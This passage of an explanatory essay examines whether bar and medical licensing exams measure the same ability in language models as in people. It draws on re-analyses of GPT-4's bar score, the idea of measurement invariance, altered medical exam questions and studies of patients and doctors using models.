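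The right comparison group depends on the claim. For a claim about "test-takers", first-timers and all July candidates are both reasonable, and they give similar answers. For a claim about lawyers, people who passed are the closest group available. But *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports a problem that Martínez raised with this comparison too. Bar candidates gain nothing by beating the pass mark, so many stop preparing once they expect to pass. He compared them to recruits who need to run a mile in seven minutes for a military fitness test and so have little reason to train for a faster time. Even an accurate percentile may therefore be higher than a model would get if those people tried for the highest score.

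### The multiple-choice score and the effect of prompting

Martínez also checked the score itself. He bought the same official multiple-choice questions and ran GPT-4 on them 50 times, compared with 18 runs in the original study. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made no significant difference.

GPT-4's score depended on the instructions it was given. It got 70.9% right when Martínez just asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he used the best of the original prompts and added sample questions with worked answers. Those results convert to about 150 and 164 points. With the written score unchanged, the total would be 290 or 304, roughly the 53rd or 68th percentile among first-timers.

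The higher result is arguably fairer, since human candidates know they are taking a bar exam and have usually practised on sample questions. But the 15-percentile-point gap comes entirely from the wording of the prompt, so any single percentile for GPT-4 looks too precise.

### The essay grades

Martínez could not check the written score the same way, because essays have no answer key. He argued instead that the grading differed from the official procedure in ways that made the result unreliable.

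Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" released by Maryland, while official graders work from detailed guidance on each question. People who had passed in Maryland wrote the answers, but nobody outside the state's board knows what grades the answers received, so they are a poor guide to whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5.

The two authors who graded GPT-4 were also not trained to grade bar exams. Trained graders first mark the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, then compare their marks until they agree on what each grade means. The two authors knew they were grading GPT-4 and had predicted three months earlier that a model would soon pass, so one would expect at least some bias.

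Katz and colleagues sent blinded samples to other lawyers, whose assessments were as high as their own or higher. This is somewhat reassuring, but those lawyers do not seem to have had an official rubric either. In the final version, Katz and colleagues add that they debated each score and tried to be somewhat conservative. They also acknowledge that they could not reproduce the NCBE's full grading process.

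The conversion of grades to points is another problem. The study's written scores match a simple proportion, in which 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, becomes 140 of the 200 available points. On a real exam, the conversion depends on how other candidates in the same state did, so a 4.2 would earn more points where most people got 3s than where most got 5s. The 140 could therefore be too high or too low even if both graders were perfectly fair.

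Martínez suspected that the written score was too high, partly because GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-3.5 on the other writing exams in OpenAI's table. He also cited a 2023 study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than average on law school exams, with grades from C- to B. Small errors in the score would change the percentile considerably. Martínez calculated that if the written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time test takers on the written half of the exam.

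Martínez accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed, since the essay grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to change that. To fall below 270, GPT-4 would have had to lose 29 points, which by the same proportional conversion means averaging about 3.3 on the written half instead of 4.2. To fail in every state, it would have had to write about as badly as ChatGPT, whose essays averaged 3.0.

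## 2025 to 2026: whether an exam measures the same ability in a model as in a person

Ranking GPT-4 against law graduates only makes sense if the exam measures the same ability in both. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it does in 2023. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) restates the doubt in terms psychologists use to compare groups of people, which makes it testable, at least in principle.

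Their argument starts from how people make tests. Test designers try out questions on a sample of the people the test is for, keep the ones that work, and use the results to decide what a score means. That meaning may not carry over to anyone else. Nobody would use the SAT, which is for older teenagers, to assess young children. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

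Sühr and colleagues also warn that publicity about models' bar exam scores encourages misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, but give no evidence that exam scores were why the lawyers trusted AI too much.

### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues use a simple model of how a test-taker's ability affects their score on one question:

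X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the score on question i, and ξ (xi) is the test-taker's level of the construct. The loading, λ_i, is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. α_i is the expected score of someone whose ξ is zero, so it is higher for easier questions. ε_i covers everything else, such as a lucky guess. For questions marked right or wrong, psychometricians often use a curve instead of a straight line, but the idea is the same.

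A test has measurement invariance if these relationships are the same in every group. The definition, from William Meredith in 1993, is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the scores on all the questions, g is the group a test-taker belongs to, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. The vertical bar means "given". The equation has to hold for every group and every level of ability ξ, so if you know a test-taker's ability, learning which group they belong to should not change your prediction of their scores.

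A maths question about baseball would probably break this rule, because British pupils would do worse on it than equally able American pupils. Models could still score far higher than people on an invariant test, because invariance does not require the groups to be equally able.

Suppose, as an invented example, that scores on recalling legal rules and on applying them correlate at 0.7 in people but only 0.1 in models. The best prediction of one score is the correlation times the other, with both measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. A person two standard deviations above the mean on recall should be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 above the mean on application, or at about the 92nd percentile of people. A model equally far above the average model on recall should be only 0.2 above the average on application, or at about the 58th percentile of models.

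The recall score could be accurate in both cases, but it would not measure legal ability in general.

A low correlation would not prove that invariance had failed. If all the models had nearly the same legal ability, their scores would differ mostly by chance, and the correlation would be low even if every question worked as it does in people.

### Why one model's score is not enough

Researchers cannot work out the terms of the equation from a single score. Ignoring ε_i, a model that scores 2 might have α_i = 0, λ_i = 1 and ξ = 2, or α_i = 1.9, λ_i = 0.1 and ξ = 1. For people, researchers can estimate α_i and λ_i from how scores on different questions vary together across many test-takers, but one model provides only one set of answers.

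Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. For an item about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers and 36% in people's.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone with a very stable personality who took the questionnaire 100 times would also give answers that varied mostly by chance. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the items, which the researchers had to leave out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that other set-ups, such as asking the model to play different characters, did not produce invariance either.

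The alternative is to test many models, but it is unclear which ones belong in the sample. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, many of them adapted from the same few originals, so many of the models in a random sample would probably be closely related. Some models only write code, and new models keep replacing old ones.

Researchers can avoid the problem by checking scores against behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* for tests of sexism, racism and moral values on 17 models. The scores did not match what the models did in tasks such as writing reference letters, and for sexism and racism they sometimes indicated the opposite. These are attitude tests, though, whereas a professional exam at least tests the kind of knowledge the job requires. Most of the evidence on professional exams comes from medicine.

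### Altered exam questions

MedQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 of its questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The researchers reasoned that a model that works out the answer should do as well as it did before the change.

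All six models did worse. Two reasoning models fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues saw the falls as a sign of pattern matching, but people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was the right answer. That is a bigger fall than either reasoning model's, although the students answered different questions.

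Tam and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this kind. Its accuracy on them rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Much of the original weakness therefore probably came from a habit of picking one of the answers offered rather than from ignorance of the subject. But the model also got worse at questions where "None of the above" was a wrong option, so it may partly have replaced that habit with one of choosing "None of the above".

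*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions more drastically. In some, for example, the model had to pick out every correct statement and got no credit for a partly correct list. The best of the 21 models tested, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

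Some of this fall is due to the test being harder, and people would surely do worse too. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, compared with five on the original exam, so guessing and elimination help much less.

Removing the options altogether also lowers scores. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini got 94.4% on MedQA cases with answer options and 75.0% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. The score of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 85.8% to 58.3%.

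Multiple-choice scores clearly overstate how well these models do without a list of answers. It is still unclear whether the scores overstate performance more for models than for people, because Bedi, Tam, Lasik and their colleagues did not give both the same altered questions.

### Whether models find the same questions hard

If an exam measures the same ability in models as in people, the questions people find hard should also be the hardest for models. Researchers can check this even with one model if it makes enough mistakes.

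The best models now make very few mistakes. According to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. As expected, its accuracy fell with difficulty, from 98.4% on easy questions to 97.3% on moderate ones and 93.2% on difficult ones, but this pattern is based on only about 22 mistakes. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored nearly as well overall but did significantly worse on questions with images.

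Gemini Pro 1.5, an older model, answered 49% of 120 ophthalmology questions correctly, compared with 73% for doctors. It tended to do better on questions that more doctors got right (*Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, 2026).

Newer models also correctly answer many questions that students often get wrong. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025), the three chatbots scored 93% to 96% on 200 German medical questions on which students averaged 35%. This could just mean that the models have more medical knowledge, in which case the questions could still measure the same ability in models and students.

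Evidence from school tests is mixed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5's answers ranked questions by difficulty much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.87, but note that the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests. In their own experiment, they asked models to answer 15 fraction problems as a typical pupil would and compared the results with those of 536 real pupils. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the correlation was only 0.24.

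It rose to about 0.9 when they told the model which skills each imaginary pupil had mastered. But this figure measures how well the model imitates pupils, not which problems are hard for the model itself. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested a related task by having ten models estimate the difficulty of 1,031 Brazilian school exam questions. Even the best model ranked the questions by difficulty only moderately well, and the models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

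Models and people thus seem to share some sense of which questions are hard, but not reliably enough for anyone to assume invariance.

### Exam scores and hospital records

Some evidence links higher exam scores among doctors to fewer patient deaths. Alaa and colleagues looked for a comparable link in models. They took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or diagnosis and matched each to 10 real patient cases in which the assessment and plan in a doctor's notes named the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and five specialised medical models on both the questions and the cases.

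The first three columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them. If a model gets a share m of the exam questions right, r of all the patient cases, and a of the cases matched to questions it got right, its accuracy on the remaining cases is (r − ma) / (1 − m). For Biomerge, that is (0.36 − 0.57 × 0.49) / 0.43, or about 19%.

| Model | MedQA | All patient cases | Cases matched to right exam answers | Cases matched to wrong exam answers |
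|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

MedQA scores did not predict how well these models did on the patient cases. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA but first on the patient cases, and the correlation between the two scores across all seven models was about −0.06. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss a real correlation.

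Alaa and colleagues also concluded that a model's right answer on the exam does little to predict its performance on similar real cases. This looks too harsh, because four of the seven models were at least 27 percentage points more accurate on cases matched to questions they had got right. Their answers to individual questions were evidence of what they knew, even though total scores did not show which model would do best with patients.

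Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was also rough. Two patients on the same drug may need very different reasoning, and real notes contain far more detail than exam questions, much of it irrelevant.

### Patients and doctors using models

A model that can diagnose a written case may still be of little use to someone who does not know which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

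On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

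Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. A doctor with a high exam score, by contrast, has usually also learned to question patients.

The data are from autumn 2024. Newer models may well do better, but the more recent evidence does not repeat the experiment. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to 60 invented cases, the product recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, for instance, it advised seeing a doctor within 24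 to 48 hours. The study tested the system alone, so it does not show what real users would have done.

Better design can help users. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two purpose-built assistants to prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the assistants were more likely than those who used the chatbot to say that they felt prepared and knew what to ask. This doesn't show that they got better care, and there was no comparison group without AI.

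In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer. The answers made the doctors more accurate overall, but despite their medical training, they sometimes trusted wrong ones. A model's exam score does not measure how often this will happen.

### The case for keeping the exams

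Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. That goes too far if the aim is only to describe what a model can do. GPT-4 answered most of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, whether or not it has anything like a lawyer's ability. That may be all that matters to a company that wants a tool to answer similar questions. But a score read only as a sample of tasks supports no conclusion about tasks that the exam leaves out.

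Exams can also be useful for ranking models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by pointing out that rankings are often more stable than scores. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues, who discuss this defence, accept that rankings can be stable, but say this holds only for models trained on the same data. Commercial language models differ in their training data, and people differ from all of them, so a stable ranking of image models gives little reason to trust a percentile that compares GPT-4 with law graduates.

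Revalidating existing exams on models is a better answer to the invariance problem. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals compare exam results with their own records and publish how well each exam predicts performance, without sharing any patient data. Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible with people, such as changing what a model learns in training.

Checking whether an exam ranks models consistently is easy, but finding out what their scores predict is harder. Tam and colleagues calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's questions rank those who take it, for their models. It was at least 0.93 in every group of subjects, where the maximum is 1. But their models ranged from very small to very large, which makes consistent rankings easier to get, and a high KR-20 doesn't show that a test measures the right ability.

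A test that works differently in models can also make them look worse than they are. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier study of the Polish exams had included a sample answer in its instructions, which biased some models towards that answer. Without it, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. GPT-4 often gave no answer on Alaa and colleagues' patient cases, so its score of 28% may understate its medical knowledge, although a doctor relying on it would still have had no answer in those cases.
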